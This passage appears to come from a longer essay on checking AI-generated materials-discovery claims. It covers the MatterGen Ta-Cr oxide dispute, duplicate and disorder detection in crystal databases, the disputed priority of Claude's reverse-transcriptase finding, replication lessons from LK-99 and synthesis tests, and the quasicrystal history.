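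The lower χ² bears on the powder's composition. It doesn't show that the powder contained the 1971 compound instead of Microsoft's, because the two have the same atomic arrangement, a conclusion that rests on the comparison of positions. Juelsholt is less certain about the composition. The fit needed a correction for the instrument, which Microsoft had not described, so Juelsholt had to assume one and accepts that the refined composition may also be wrong. Even with thermal motion fixed at about a tenth of the refined value, though, the tantalum share was 0.41, well above one third.

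The other evidence doesn't decide between the two compositions. If Microsoft mixed two chromium atoms for every tantalum atom, the powder as a whole should have that ratio. Juelsholt's phases give an overall ratio of about 1.8 and Microsoft's give about 2.1, both reasonably close to 2. Microsoft's X-ray spectroscopy found chromium with charges of both 3+ and 4+. Ta₁/₃Cr₂/₃O₂ needs equal amounts of the two for its charges to balance, while Ta₀.₄₃Cr₀.₅₇O₂ needs about one in four chromium ions to be 4+, so finding both charges fits either composition. Measuring the composition of individual grains would be a better test.

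Juelsholt did not contact the Microsoft team before publishing, so the paper doesn't include the team's explanation of the motionless atoms. The paper also doesn't show that MatterGen mostly copies known compounds. Juelsholt checked the model's other public proposals and found no previously reported compounds, except some iron oxides that Zeni and colleagues had already described as probable ordered versions of disordered crystals.

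### Whether a new composition is a new material

Chemists already knew that tantalum and chromium form a solid solution with the rutile structure, from pure CrO₂ up to a tantalum share of about 65%. Nobody had reported the exact composition Ta₁/₃Cr₂/₃O₂, so it was new in that sense, but it fell in the middle of the known range.

If every unreported composition counts as a new material, discovery becomes very easy. Changing the tantalum share in steps of one percentage point would give 65 materials from this series alone, and smaller steps would give more. But a small change in composition can greatly change a material's properties. La₂CuO₄ is an insulator, but replacing about 7.5% of its lanthanum with strontium makes it a superconductor. A rule that no composition within a known solid solution counts as new would exclude this superconductor.

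Juelsholt would count a new composition as important if the region of the phase diagram, the structure or the elements are unexplored, or if the exact composition matters for a property. This rule seems sensible. Ta₁/₃Cr₂/₃O₂ doesn't meet the first condition, because the series was known. Whether it meets the second depends on the bulk modulus. Microsoft measured 169 GPa, while the known Ta₁/₂Cr₁/₂O₂ has a reported value of 181 GPa, which is closer to the target of 200 GPa.

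Juelsholt's conclusion that the known compound is harder is too strong, because bulk modulus is only a rough guide to hardness and the two numbers come from different experiments. Microsoft gave the referees an earlier estimate of 158 ± 11 GPa, so a gap of 12 GPa may mean little. Still, these numbers give no reason to think the new composition is special.

Microsoft told the referees that the synthesis was a proof of concept and that it wasn't claiming a useful material. That is a fair description of the experiment, in which a model proposed a composition and a laboratory made something close to it with roughly the intended stiffness. "A new composition in a known series" would have been a more accurate label than "a novel material", though even that is accurate only if Microsoft's composition is right.

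### Why software misses duplicates

A crystal has no natural starting point or preferred axes, so infinitely many files can describe it. Vitaliy Kurlin, a mathematician at the University of Liverpool, compares a crystal file to a photograph, which shows an object from only one of many angles. Kurlin (2026) also points out in *Duplicate dilemma* that tiny movements of atoms can abruptly change the smallest repeating cell. If every second atom in a row moves by a thousandth of an ångström, the pattern repeats after two atoms instead of one, so the smallest cell doubles in size.

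One solution is to compare distances between atoms, which don't depend on the cell. *Accelerating Material Property Prediction using Generically Complete Isometry Invariants* (2024) gives a small example, a crystal of lutetium and silicon with four atoms in its cell. For each atom, a program lists the distances to its two nearest neighbours. Two of the atoms have both neighbours at 2.481 Å and the other two have both at 2.881 Å. Merging identical rows gives this fingerprint:

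| Share of atoms | Nearest neighbour | Second nearest |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.481 Å | 2.481 Å |
| 50% | 2.881 Å | 2.881 Å |

A file that used a cell twice as large would list eight atoms instead of four, but the shares and distances would be the same. Real searches use many more neighbours. The calculation also takes little computing power. *New Crystal Structures Hide in Plain Sight* (2026) fingerprinted 170,513 ICSD structures on a desktop computer in about 35 minutes. It used the fingerprints to find a crystal's closest relatives, which is the right kind of search for testing a claim that a structure is different in kind. But it fingerprinted only ordered ICSD entries, so finding a disordered relative would require a separate search.

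Programs also need a tolerance below which they ignore differences. Suppose the tolerance is 0.10 Å, crystal B differs from both A and C by 0.08 Å, and A and C differ by 0.16 Å. B then matches both A and C, but A doesn't match C. A program that starts with A will merge B into it and count two distinct crystals. If it starts with B, it will merge both of the others into it and count one.

Kurlin argues that any fixed tolerance has this problem, because a long enough chain of tiny changes can connect any two crystals. He would therefore call two crystals the same only if they match exactly, and otherwise report the distance between them. This is logically tidy, but somebody still has to decide whether a distance of 0.05 Å means a new compound. Kurlin and his doctoral student Daniel Widdowson use a cutoff of 0.01 Å to flag near-duplicates. That works well for finding copied data, but it would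 probably miss the match between the two tantalum–chromium oxides, whose metal–oxygen bonds differ by about 0.03 to 0.05 Å.

A predicted crystal may also seem new when it is only an ordered version of a known disordered one. In *Navigating Order-(Dis)Order Family Trees via Group-Subgroup Transitions*, Yamazaki and colleagues call the disordered crystal the "parent" of its ordered versions. Their program works out which more symmetrical structures a predicted crystal could have come from, then searches the ICSD for disordered crystals with those structures. It found known parents for 21 of 35 compounds that the A-Lab had reported making.

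Yamazaki and colleagues' program found known parents for only 0.7% of a sample of 50,000 GNoME structures, compared with 23% of a Materials Project subset. This is compatible with Jakob and colleagues' estimate that at least 80% of GNoME's compounds are probably disordered, because many of them could be disordered without having a known parent. Jakob and colleagues' network predicts whether elements would mix, while the program looks for a disordered crystal that somebody has already reported.

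The 0.7% is also a lower bound, because the program concentrates on arrangements that fit inside the parent's own repeating cell. TaCr₂O₆, the best-known example of the problem, has a cell three times as tall as its parent's, so the program would probably miss it.

The design of the generative model matters too. When both models were trained on the Materials Project subset, 6.9% of the crystals MatterGen generated had known disordered parents, compared with 3.4% for WyFormer, which builds crystals from symmetry rules. Many of MatterGen's ordered children had no symmetry beyond the repetition of the cell, which is true of fewer than 1% of ICSD crystals. DFT calculations put 80% to 90% of such children from MatterGen and another model within 100 meV per atom of the hull, so a stability filter at Microsoft's threshold would let most of them through.

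### When a duplicate is legitimate

Databases also share entries with each other and contain duplicates of their own. *LeMat-Bulk* (2025) used another fingerprint to find 50,580 entries shared by Alexandria and the Materials Project, and about 4,700 duplicates within the Materials Project alone. Adding up the sizes of these databases therefore overstates how many distinct crystals they contain.

Widdowson and Kurlin applied their distance method to GNoME's database and found 1,224 pairs of exact duplicates, 43 triplets and one quadruplet, according to *Duplicate structures haunt crystallography databases*, a feature in *Chemical & Engineering News* (Chawla, 2025). These make up less than 1% of the database, so removing the extras would hardly shorten DeepMind's list. But exact duplicates are odd, because the simulation should move the atoms at least slightly after a program replaces one element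 with another. Widdowson said this process would explain near-duplicates, but that exact ones were "difficult to justify".

The Liverpool researchers also flagged 8,343 near-duplicates in the Cambridge Structural Database, a collection of more than 1.4 million measured organic and metal-organic crystals. Replying for the organization that maintains the database, Johnson, Bruno and colleagues (2026) explained in *Duplicate Dilemma* that it is a record of published results, so repeated measurements belong in it. One early paper, for instance, reported six measurements of the same compound at various temperatures and X-ray wavelengths. Researchers may also publish an improved model based on old data, and the database links such entries to each other.

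Johnson and colleagues agreed that some matches point to a real problem. Kurlin's group had earlier found five pairs of entries with identical coordinates but different elements, such as samarium in one and europium in the other. Journals investigated, and three structures were corrected or retracted. Kurlin counts only two retracted papers and complains that thousands of other near-duplicates have not been investigated. The five pairs were not all suspicious in the same way, since the original 1976 paper for one pair had stated that the atomic positions in its platinum and palladium compounds were not significantly different.

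Both sides have a good case because they use the database for different purposes. A historical record should keep both measurements of a compound, but a count of distinct crystals should include only one. The Cambridge database already offers subsets with one best entry per crystal form. The same defence doesn't apply to GNoME, because its list of predictions has no history of repeated experiments to preserve.

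Fabricated entries are worse, because they can make a real discovery look old. *Duplicate entries in the Protein Data Bank* (Wlodawer, Dauter and colleagues, 2025) proposes removing or clearly marking duplicates in that database of protein structures and checking each newly submitted structure for uniqueness. Honest mistakes can also make a real discovery look old. As of March 2025, the Materials Project listed a rutile form of Ta₂CrO₆ as experimentally verified, although Juelsholt notes that the structure is distorted at that composition.

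### Anthropic's enzyme system

Similar disputes arise in biology. On 23 September 2026, the AI company Anthropic announced that its model Claude had found array-associated reverse transcriptases (ART), a previously undescribed enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria. A reverse transcriptase copies RNA into DNA (Constantin, 2026, *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown*). In ART, the gene for this enzyme sits beside a partner gene and a row of 3 to 21 copies of a short DNA repeat. The layout resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists adapted for editing genes.

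Anthropic asked Claude to find new reverse transcriptase systems in a database of 1.9 billion protein clusters. The agents worked for 21.5 hours without human input and filed 19 reports for people to review. One agent, reading the raw DNA next to an unusual enzyme, wrote that it could see a repeating pattern "by eye". It counted the repeats, compared them with known systems and searched the literature before reporting the find. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's Wet Lab and the Disputed Claude Enzyme Claim* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that Claude had done this "with only high-level direction from our scientists".

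Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, disputes that Claude's discovery was new or independent. He says his team had studied the same system for four years. Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026) reports his claim that his unpublished doctoral work described the pattern first. The team had also often used Claude in its research and given it important findings. Anadolu Ajansı's *Claude'un keşfettiği açıklanan enzim sistemini 4 yıldır çalışan biyolog* (2026) reports that he suspects Claude's discovery drew on those findings.

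If the earlier description was unpublished, the agent's literature search could not have found it. "Previously undescribed" could then be true of the published literature even if the Copenhagen team had the result first. That would support Anthropic's claim to have announced something new to most biologists, but not a claim to have found it first.

Whether Claude found the system independently depends on its training data, which outsiders can't search. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that Rodríguez Mestre said the finding matched his team's work. The match is weak evidence of copying, because two groups that independently study a real system should describe it the same way. Claude's choice of this system is slightly stronger evidence, because a model that had learned about it would be more likely to notice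 it among some 200,000 enzyme clusters, though nobody knows how much more likely.

The agents' logs support Anthropic's account that Claude worked from the DNA sequence, but they can't show why it focused on that stretch of DNA. Searching the training data for the Copenhagen team's conversations would provide much stronger evidence, as would finding an unusual detail or mistake in both the team's unpublished notes and Claude's report.

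ART can be a discovery even though nobody knows what it does. Biologists reported the first CRISPR repeats in 1987, two decades before an experiment showed that they help bacteria resist viruses. But not knowing what ART does limits how different in kind we can say it is. Constantin reports that Anthropic's scientists showed that cells produce a set of distinct short RNAs from the repeats, but had not yet shown that the enzyme is active or that it acts on those RNAs. Until they do, we can say only that ART resembles CRISPR in its layout.

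## Replicating the result

Even after a chemist has identified a powder and searched the literature, the claim rests on one sample from one furnace. Other people can check it in several ways, from rerunning the original software to making the compound by a different route. The checks that take less work expose only some kinds of mistake, and the more demanding ones are harder to interpret when they fail.

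### What each check can rule out

*Report on reproducibility in condensed matter physics* (Akrap, Bordelon et al., 2025) distinguishes reproducibility (getting the same result from the same data) from replicability (getting a consistent result from new data). Only the last three checks below produce new data.

| Check | Mistakes it can expose | Mistakes it will usually miss |
|---|---|---|
| Rerun the original code | Missing files, undocumented steps, numbers that nobody can regenerate | Anything wrong with the data or the method |
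| Reanalyse the raw data | A wrong phase in a fit, an alternative that nobody tried | A contaminated or mislabelled sample |
| Repeat the synthesis on the same robot | A spilled powder, a one-off furnace fault | A miscalibrated furnace, an impure stock of powder |
| Use the same method in another laboratory | Faults peculiar to the first laboratory | An impurity that the recipe itself produces |
| Use a different method in another laboratory | Mistakes built into the recipe or the measurement | Assumptions that both laboratories share |

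The chemists who challenged the A-Lab's results needed only the second check. It makes sense to work down the table from the cheapest check to the most expensive, and to stop once a claim fails.

Repeating a synthesis on the same robot is less reassuring than it might seem, because the robot can repeat the same error. Dairaghi notes that robots are much more consistent over time than people. That makes their runs easier to compare, but a robot whose furnace is 50 °C too hot will overheat every sample by the same amount.

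Only the last check can expose a mistake in the recipe itself. But Akrap and colleagues urge caution about it, arguing that two groups using very different techniques have not replicated each other's work, and that any agreement between them may come from confirmation bias. This is a fair warning, and one safeguard is to write down before the experiment which result would count against the claim.

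### LK-99

A 2023 superconductor claim, made by researchers rather than an AI system, shows why the last two checks differ. On 22 July, a South Korean team reported that LK-99, a lead phosphate containing some copper, conducts electricity without resistance at ordinary pressure and at temperatures up to about 400 K (127 °C). Every record-setting superconductor since 1994 had needed very high pressure. The team's evidence included a sharp drop in resistance, a change in magnetism near 400 K and a video of a sample partly floating above a magnet. Because the experiments needed no high-pressure equipment, many laboratories tried to repeat them within weeks.

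Researchers soon suspected an impurity. The Korean recipe also produces copper sulfide (Cu₂S), whose atoms rearrange at about 380 K. In *First order transition in Pb₁₀₋ₓCuₓ(PO₄)₆O* (2023), Zhu, Wu and colleagues measured copper sulfide on its own and found that its resistivity fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 as it cooled through this temperature, but never reached zero. *Synthesis and characterisation of LK-99* (2023) surveyed the early attempts and found that none had reproduced room-temperature superconductivity.

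Other groups then removed the impurity. According to *The characteristics of LK-99 by Cu2S removal using ammonia solution* (2023), the jump in resistivity near 380 K disappeared after the researchers washed the copper sulfide out of their samples.

The most complete test came from the University of Houston. For *Replication and study of anomalies in LK-99* (Habamahoro, Bontke and colleagues, 2023), the physicists compared samples made in three ways:

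| Sample | Copper sulfide present? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| LK-99 made by the Korean recipe | Yes | Magnetic and electrical anomalies like those in the original report |
| LK-99 made by a different route | No | No anomalies, and a resistivity typical of an insulator |
| Copper sulfide alone | Yes | The same kinds of anomaly |

A laboratory that had only followed the recipe would have reproduced most of the original evidence and might have announced a confirmation. The other two samples showed that the signals came from the copper sulfide. Chemists can test a material made by a robot in the same way, by making the target material from different starting powders and measuring the suspected known phase separately.

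Calculations didn't settle the matter. Habamahoro and colleagues note that numerous theoretical papers reached the opposite conclusion from the experiments.

LK-99 received this scrutiny because a room-temperature superconductor would be extremely valuable. Most claims attract much less scrutiny. Akrap and colleagues point out that when a line of research fades, it is often unclear whether physicists stopped believing the central claim or just moved on to another topic. An unremarkable oxide on a list of 381,000 could stay in a database for decades without anyone trying to make it.

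### How often chemists can repeat each other's work

A failed replication is hard to interpret without knowing how often competent chemists fail to make compounds that are known to exist. Boström, Emmerling and colleagues (2024), in *How Reproducible is the Synthesis of Zr–Porphyrin Metal–Organic Frameworks?*, measured this failure rate for two porous crystals in which organic molecules link clusters of zirconium and oxygen. Ten research groups received the same instructions for making both crystals, which the lead laboratory had already used to make pure samples.

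Only one of the ten groups produced a pure sample of the first crystal, PCN-222, though seven of the samples contained at least some of it. Three groups produced largely pure samples of the second, PCN-224, but in a disordered form, and no group obtained the ordered structure.

The groups had followed the same recipe in slightly different conditions. Their reaction vessels ranged from 20 to 50 ml, which affects the pressure, and their laboratories were in climates from desert to humid subtropical. Boström and colleagues suspect that varying amounts of water explain part of the difference. Tiny crystals left over from earlier work might also steer a reaction towards one product.

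A failed replication is strong evidence against a claimed compound only if the recipe is reliable. Suppose a chemist gives the compound a 50% chance of being real, and the recipe would produce it only one time in ten if it is. One failed attempt should lower that chance to about 47%, and ten independent failures to about 26%. If the recipe would instead work nine times in ten, a single failure should lower the chance to about 9%.

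These porous crystals form in solution and have many related structures with similar energies, so the one-in-ten figure doesn't apply to oxides made in a furnace. Robots could control some of the variation between experimenters, but not variables that nobody has identified.

### The experimenters' regress

The sociologist Harry Collins saw a deeper problem in disputed replications, which he called the experimenters' regress. Around 1970, the physicist Joseph Weber reported that large metal bars had detected gravitational waves, but other physicists built detectors that found none. They needed a good detector to learn whether detectable waves were reaching the Earth, but to tell whether a detector was good, they needed to know whether it should be detecting waves. Perovic (2017), in *Experimenter's regress argument, empiricism, and the calibration of the Large Hadron Collider*, explains that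 Collins thought only an agreement from outside the experiment could break this circle.

Testing a predicted crystal can be circular, because researchers may need to know whether the compound can be made before they can judge whether the test worked. If a robot fails to make the compound, the prediction may be wrong, or the robot may be bad at making compounds of that kind. If the robot's software identifies the compound in the product, it may have misread the diffraction pattern.

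The physicist and historian Allan Franklin answered that scientists can break the circle by calibration (Franklin 2008, *Experiment in Physics*). They test the apparatus with a surrogate signal, a known input that resembles the unknown one. Weber's critics put pulses of energy into their bars and confirmed that the detectors registered them, which gave them reason to trust the detectors whether or not gravitational waves existed.

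Calibration works only if the surrogate signal is similar enough to the real one. Weber objected that real waves might produce a signal with a different shape from the pulses. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Experiment in Physics*, Franklin replies that the gravitational-wave case is not typical of physics. The notes also discuss another of Collins's examples, in which a scientist struggled to build a second copy of a laser. Collins accepted that it was always clear whether a laser was working, so that case involved no regress.

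Known compounds are the obvious surrogates for a robot laboratory. In *How the AI-assisted discovery and synthesis of a ternary oxide highlights capability gaps*, Montoya, Grimley and colleagues (2024) tested predictions in six families of oxides and checked whether known compounds from the same families, which they called control phases, also formed. Four of the six families had known three-element oxides, and the experiments produced one in each of those four. The furnaces could evidently drive reactions of this type, so a faulty furnace is unlikely to explain the failure of the predicted compounds.

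Weber's objection still partly applies here, because only known compounds have published recipes. The A-Lab, for example, did much better with previously reported targets than with the others. Testing a robot only on known compounds therefore overstates its ability to make new ones. Recently discovered compounds would be more demanding surrogates if chemists kept them out of the recipe software's training data.

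The identification software needs a separate test on compounds that are known to be disordered but also have an ordered version in a database. The test should measure how often the software wrongly reports the ordered version. Even if it makes no such mistake on 30 samples, its true error rate could be as high as about 10%, since software with that error rate would get through 30 samples without a mistake about one time in 24.

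### The Florida test of 34 predictions

In November 2026, Di Gianluca and colleagues at the University of Florida published one of the most informative tests so far of compounds that databases list as stable. They used arc melting, in which an electric arc melts pieces of metal together under argon. Each melt lasts 15 to 30 seconds, and the chemist turns the button over and remelts it two to four times. The method is cheap and fast, and avoids the repeated grinding and firing of ordinary powder synthesis.

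The team took its 34 targets, each with three elements, from three lists:

- Ten came from combinations of elements with no reported three-element compound. They lay within 100 meV per atom of the hull in the Materials Project and OQMD.
- Sixteen came from combinations with exactly one reported three-element compound. OQMD listed them on its hull when the team chose them.
- Eight came from Alexandria's hull and had a predicted probability of disorder below 20%, according to the disorder network of Jakob and colleagues.

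All the targets had to suit arc melting and use elements that the laboratory had in stock. The team made 59 buttons for the 34 compositions. It made some of the extras to correct a weighing error or because it had lost too much material during melting. It also heated eight samples for a week at 1,000 °C, which gives atoms time to settle into an ordered arrangement.

To identify the products, the researchers compared each X-ray pattern with known compounds, predicted structures and disordered versions of the ordered structures. They thus tried the alternatives that the A-Lab's original analysis had left out. The outcomes were:

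| Outcome | Number of targets |
|---|---|
| An ordered structure that a database predicts to be on the hull | 6 |
| An ordered structure with a higher energy than the predicted one | 2 |
| A disordered parent of the predicted structure | 10 |
| Another solid solution | 1 |
| A mixture of other phases | 11 |
| Unresolved | 4 |

Three of the six compounds in the first row were new: GdPt₂Ge, TiPt₅Si and ZrPt₅Si. The team had selected GdPt₂Ge from OQMD, but it formed with the different structure predicted in Alexandria. A fourth compound, YAl₃Cu₂, had a new composition, but its aluminium and copper atoms were mostly but not fully ordered, and chemists already knew its structure type from another mixture of the same elements.

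The second row contains a fourth new structure. A 1974 paper had listed the composition YCoSi₃ but gave no structure. The sample formed an ordered structure with a calculated energy 8 meV per atom higher than that of the predicted structure.

The remaining three ordered compounds, YSnCu, ScCrC₂ and YCoSi, were already known. The team had relied mainly on database labels to screen out known compounds, and found the earlier papers only in a later search. The Materials Project labelled YSnCu "theoretical" even though it is in the ICSD.

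The ten disordered parents are the largest group after the mixtures. In three of them, X-rays could not distinguish the disordered structure from the predicted one, so these products could have the predicted structures. Two of the three contain iron and cobalt, which scatter X-rays almost equally.

Eight of the 34 targets formed an ordered compound, but only three of those were completely new. None of the ten targets from the first list formed an ordered compound. Three of the sixteen from the second list did, and all three were completely new. Five of the eight from the third list did, but three of those were known compounds.

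### Three filters and their limits

Di Gianluca and colleagues then looked for checks that could have separated the successes from the failures in advance, and they recommend three. The predicted probability of disorder should be below 20%, the compound should lie below OQMD's hull, and the structure should be dynamically stable, which means that any small movement of its atoms raises its energy. If some small movement lowers the energy, the atoms will settle into a different arrangement.

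Eleven of the 34 targets pass all three filters. Eight of those eleven formed an ordered compound, and none of the other 23 did. The filters also require little computation, because the energies are already in the databases and neural networks, rather than new DFT calculations, estimate the other two quantities.

The success rate of 8 in 11 is probably too high for new targets, because the team chose the filters after seeing which compounds had formed. The eight successes also include the three known compounds, and the disorder network was trained on crystals that chemists had already made. Without the three known compounds, five of eight targets formed. That is still much better than zero out of 23, so another laboratory should apply the filters to a new list of targets before making any of them.

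A failure in this experiment also doesn't prove that a compound can't exist. Arc melting starts from a liquid, and a sample that cools quickly can keep the disorder of the hot material. Even after a week at 1,000 °C, Hf₂MoIr and Sc₃Pd₂Cu lacked the predicted order. The ordered versions might be stable only at lower temperatures, where the atoms move too slowly to form them.

Montoya and colleagues isolated a new calcium–ruthenium oxide in a narrow temperature range around 550 °C. At higher temperatures it turned into the well-known CaRuO₃, so a single firing at 1,000 °C would have produced only the known compound. A record of a failed synthesis should therefore name the method, as in "did not form by arc melting".

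### Why other laboratories report such different success rates

The Florida result falls in the middle of a very wide range:

| Test | Predicted structures that formed | Of those, not reported before |
|---|---|---|
| Gautier and colleagues | 15 of 16 | 15 |
| Prein and colleagues | 7 of 24 | 1 |
| Di Gianluca and colleagues | 6 of 34 | 3 |
| Montoya and colleagues | 0 of 12 | 0 |
| Narayan and colleagues | 0 of 15 | 0 |

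The highest rate comes from a narrow search. *Prediction and accelerated laboratory discovery of previously unknown 18-electron ABX compounds* (Gautier, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) covers compounds of three elements in equal amounts with 18 outer electrons per formula unit. Chemists had made 83 of the 483 possible members of this family. Calculations predicted that 54 of the other 400 would be stable. The group tried to make 16 of these, also by arc melting.

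It helped that chemists already understood this family well and that the targets had large margins of stability. Di Gianluca and colleagues note that the six products that came out pure lay at least 130 meV per atom below the hull Gautier's group had calculated, about five times the median margin of the eight Florida successes. A calculation error of 50 meV could easily overturn a margin of 26 meV, but not one of 130 meV.

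Narayan, Rubeck and colleagues (2015), in *Computational and experimental investigation for new transition metal selenides and sulfides*, made nearly the opposite choice. They looked at 27 combinations of elements with no known three-element compound. To avoid missing anything, they accepted candidates up to 100 meV per atom above the hull, and estimated that only 5% to 10% of such candidates would be real. All 15 attempts failed, which would happen between 21% and 46% of the time at those rates. The result is therefore close to what they expected, and doesn't show that their calculations were unusually bad.

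The method may have contributed too. Sulfur and selenium evaporate easily, which limited the reactions in sealed tubes to about 700 °C. The team also tried hotter reactions in a flowing gas and, for one combination, thin films grown at 300 °C. The team did not rule out that other methods would produce some of the compounds.

Many of the oxides Montoya and colleagues targeted were difficult to make because they required precious metals to take on unusually high charges. Silver oxide also decomposes at 200 to 300 °C, below the temperatures at which most solid powders react quickly. The team did find two new phases of calcium, ruthenium and oxygen, and isolated one to study in detail, but had predicted neither. The program therefore succeeded at suggesting promising mixtures but failed at predicting crystals.

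Prein's group reports a higher success rate than the one in the table. For *A Synthesizability-Guided Pipeline for Materials Discovery* (Prein, O'Leary and colleagues, 2025), they screened 4.4 million computed structures and tried to make 24 oxides. Eight samples stuck to their crucibles, so the paper excludes them and gives the success rate as 7 of 16. That is reasonable for testing the predictions, since nobody knows what those eight samples contained, but less reasonable for estimating how often the whole procedure works.

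Most of the seven were already known, even though the group had used an AI model to search the web for earlier reports. The researchers also list a new form of Y₂MnFeO₆, but it made up only 3.3% of its sample, which also contained two known forms. Because the new form was so scarce, researchers need to make a purer sample before anyone relies on it.

None of these rates applies to the databases as a whole. Each group chose targets that suited its equipment and interests, and its rate depends on both the quality of the predictions and the quality of its synthesis.

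### Choosing what to test

There are hundreds of thousands of candidates and few laboratories to test them, so researchers can test either a random sample or the boldest predictions, depending on what they want to know.

The way to judge a list of compounds is to try to make a random sample of them. If laboratories attempt 40 entries chosen at random from a list of 381,000 and 10 form, the best estimate is that the same procedure could make 25% of the list, or about 95,000 compounds, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 13% to 41%. The width of this interval depends on the number of attempts and hardly at all on the length of the list, so 40 attempts are informative even for a very long list.

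Known compounds can help separate bad predictions from bad synthesis. If the same procedure makes only half of the comparable known compounds, a 25% success rate on the predicted compounds suggests that about 50% of them are real. This correction depends on how closely the known compounds resemble the predicted ones, which is Weber's objection again.

A strictly random sample would include plutonium compounds that few laboratories could handle. Researchers can exclude these before drawing the sample, as long as they apply the result only to the rest of the list. Sampling separately from entries with high and low predicted disorder would also be worthwhile, because it would test the disorder predictions too.

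Testing the boldest entries makes more sense when a particular claim matters, such as a predicted superconductor or a crystal that breaks a trusted rule. One success can be important even if the rest of the list is poor. But it is weak evidence about the other entries, and a company could advertise one success from a list that is almost entirely wrong. A single failed attempt is also hard to interpret, so several laboratories should test each bold claim, using at least two methods.

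For databases such as GNoME's, most of the effort should go to testing random samples of the entries, because there is no reliable overall success rate. Laboratories should publish the list of selected materials before they start, so that they can't leave out failures unnoticed. Akrap and colleagues recommend that researchers always report how many samples they tested, which is necessary for calculating a success rate.

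### When several models agree

Asking several AI models is much cheaper than asking several laboratories, but it doesn't replace a new experiment. Suppose five networks are each wrong about 10% of compounds, and their mistakes are independent. All five will be wrong about only one compound in 100,000. Now suppose all five learned from the same database, 5% of its labels are wrong, and every network has learned those errors. The five will then agree on a wrong answer for about 5% of compounds, and adding a sixth network trained on the same database won't help.

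Such errors can arise from the training labels, as Prein and colleagues' work shows. They trained two networks to predict whether chemists could make a compound, one from its formula and the other mainly from its structure. For both, they used the Materials Project's "theoretical" label to decide which compounds chemists had already made. They later made three compounds labeled "theoretical" even though the ICSD contained similar structures. Every model trained on those labels would learn that nobody had made these compounds, and the models' agreement would look like confirmation.

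Combining the two networks still seems to have helped. In preliminary work, the group chose nine targets with the formula network alone, and all nine failed. That network favoured complicated ordered arrangements of metals that would probably mix in a furnace. The structure network tended to reject those arrangements, but it tended to favour chemically unrealistic compounds such as AsH₄F₇. Models that use different information can correct some of each other's mistakes, but they can't correct a mistake in the labels they share.

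Comparing databases has a similar limit. Of the 31 Florida targets that appear in more than one of the three databases, 14 lie below the hull in one and above it in another. Agreement between databases therefore gives some protection against a calculation error or a missing competitor, but not against disorder.

Agreement between tests is stronger evidence when the tests rely on different sources. The disorder network was trained on measured crystals, whereas the hull energies come from DFT, so a compound that passes both Florida filters has passed two fairly different tests. The filter for dynamic stability is less independent because its network was trained on DFT calculations.

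## When the result holds and theory has to change

When a surprising result passes independent tests, the accepted theory has to change, though usually only in part. Working out which part can take longer than confirming the result. The best-known case in crystallography took ten years and did not involve AI.

### Quasicrystals

On 8 April 1982 Dan Shechtman, an Israeli materials scientist working at the US National Bureau of Standards, put a rapidly cooled alloy of aluminium and manganese in an electron microscope. The diffraction pattern had rings of ten sharp spots. Their sharpness meant that the atoms were ordered over long distances, but according to the textbooks no crystal could have tenfold symmetry.

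The textbook rule is a theorem about patterns that repeat at regular intervals. A rotation through an angle θ can leave such a pattern unchanged only if 2 cos θ is a whole number. This is because the rotation moves each repeat onto another, so whole numbers can describe it, and in a flat pattern 2 cos θ is the sum of two of those numbers. Rotations of 180°, 120°, 90° and 60° meet this condition, but a rotation of 36° doesn't, because 2 cos 36° is about 1.618.

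The theorem is correct, and Shechtman's alloy doesn't violate it. The mistake was to assume that only a repeating arrangement can produce sharp spots. One counterexample is a row of atoms separated by long gaps (L) and short gaps (S). The row starts as a single L, and at each step every L becomes LS and every S becomes L, which gives L, LS, LSL, LSLLS, LSLLSLSL and so on. The pattern never repeats, because the ratio of long to short gaps approaches the golden ratio, about 1.618, which no ratio of whole numbers equals. But the rule fixes every position, and such a row gives sharp diffraction peaks. The crystallographer Alan Mackay showed in 1982 that the Penrose tiling, a two-dimensional relative of this row, gives sharp spots with tenfold symmetry.

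Shechtman and three colleagues reported the alloy in November 1984 in *Metallic Phase with Long-Range Orientational Order and No Translational Symmetry*. Within weeks the physicists Dov Levine and Paul Steinhardt published a theory of such structures and named them quasicrystals.

Linus Pauling, whose rules for ionic crystals chemists had trusted for decades, became the most prominent sceptic. In 1985 he argued that the alloy consisted of twins, which are ordinary crystals grown together at fixed angles. Twins can appear to have a forbidden symmetry because their diffraction spots combine into one pattern.

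Demanding that Shechtman rule out twinning was useful because twins were a familiar cause of misleading patterns and the twinning explanation made testable predictions. If twins caused the pattern, a small enough region would contain only one twin and lack the tenfold symmetry, and some spots would lie slightly away from their ideal positions. Shechtman had already searched for twins with the microscope and found none. The demand for X-ray evidence was also useful because electrons often scatter more than once. The first quasicrystals were too small and defective for the best X-ray methods, but by 1987 groups in France and Japan had grown much larger ones from other alloys. X-ray patterns from these crystals confirmed the symmetry and persuaded most crystallographers.

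Other objections only caused delay, because no experiment could have answered them. Shechtman's group leader gave him a textbook to read and later asked him to leave the group. The *Journal of Applied Physics* rejected an early version of the work in 1984 on the grounds that it would not interest physicists.

Pauling's objection became less useful over time. In 1987 he proposed twins of a different cubic crystal, with 820 atoms in its repeating cell. A large enough cell can imitate any quasicrystal. In the row of atoms, a repeating unit with 8 long and 5 short gaps has a ratio of 1.600, about 1.1% from the golden ratio, and one with 13 long and 8 short gaps is about 0.4% away. Whenever a sharper measurement excludes one cell, a sceptic can propose a bigger one. Pauling, who remained unconvinced until his death in 1994, could have avoided this by saying in advance how closely the spots would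 have to match a quasicrystal's pattern before he gave up the twinning explanation.

In 1992 the International Union of Crystallography changed its definition of a crystal to "any solid having an essentially discrete diffraction diagram", whether or not its atoms form a repeating pattern. The crystallographic restriction theorem and the 230 space groups still hold for every crystal whose pattern does repeat.

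### Charge and screening in a dusty plasma

Physicists at Emory University used neural networks as a measuring instrument and found a conflict with theory in dusty plasma, an ionized gas with small charged particles floating in it. Yu, Abdelaleem and colleagues (*Learning force laws in many-body systems*, 2023) floated between 9 and 18 plastic spheres, each about a hundredth of a millimetre across, in argon plasma above an electrode. A magnet kept them swirling while a laser system tracked them in three dimensions. *PNAS* published the work in 2025 as *Physics-tailored machine learning reveals unexpected physics in dusty plasmas*.

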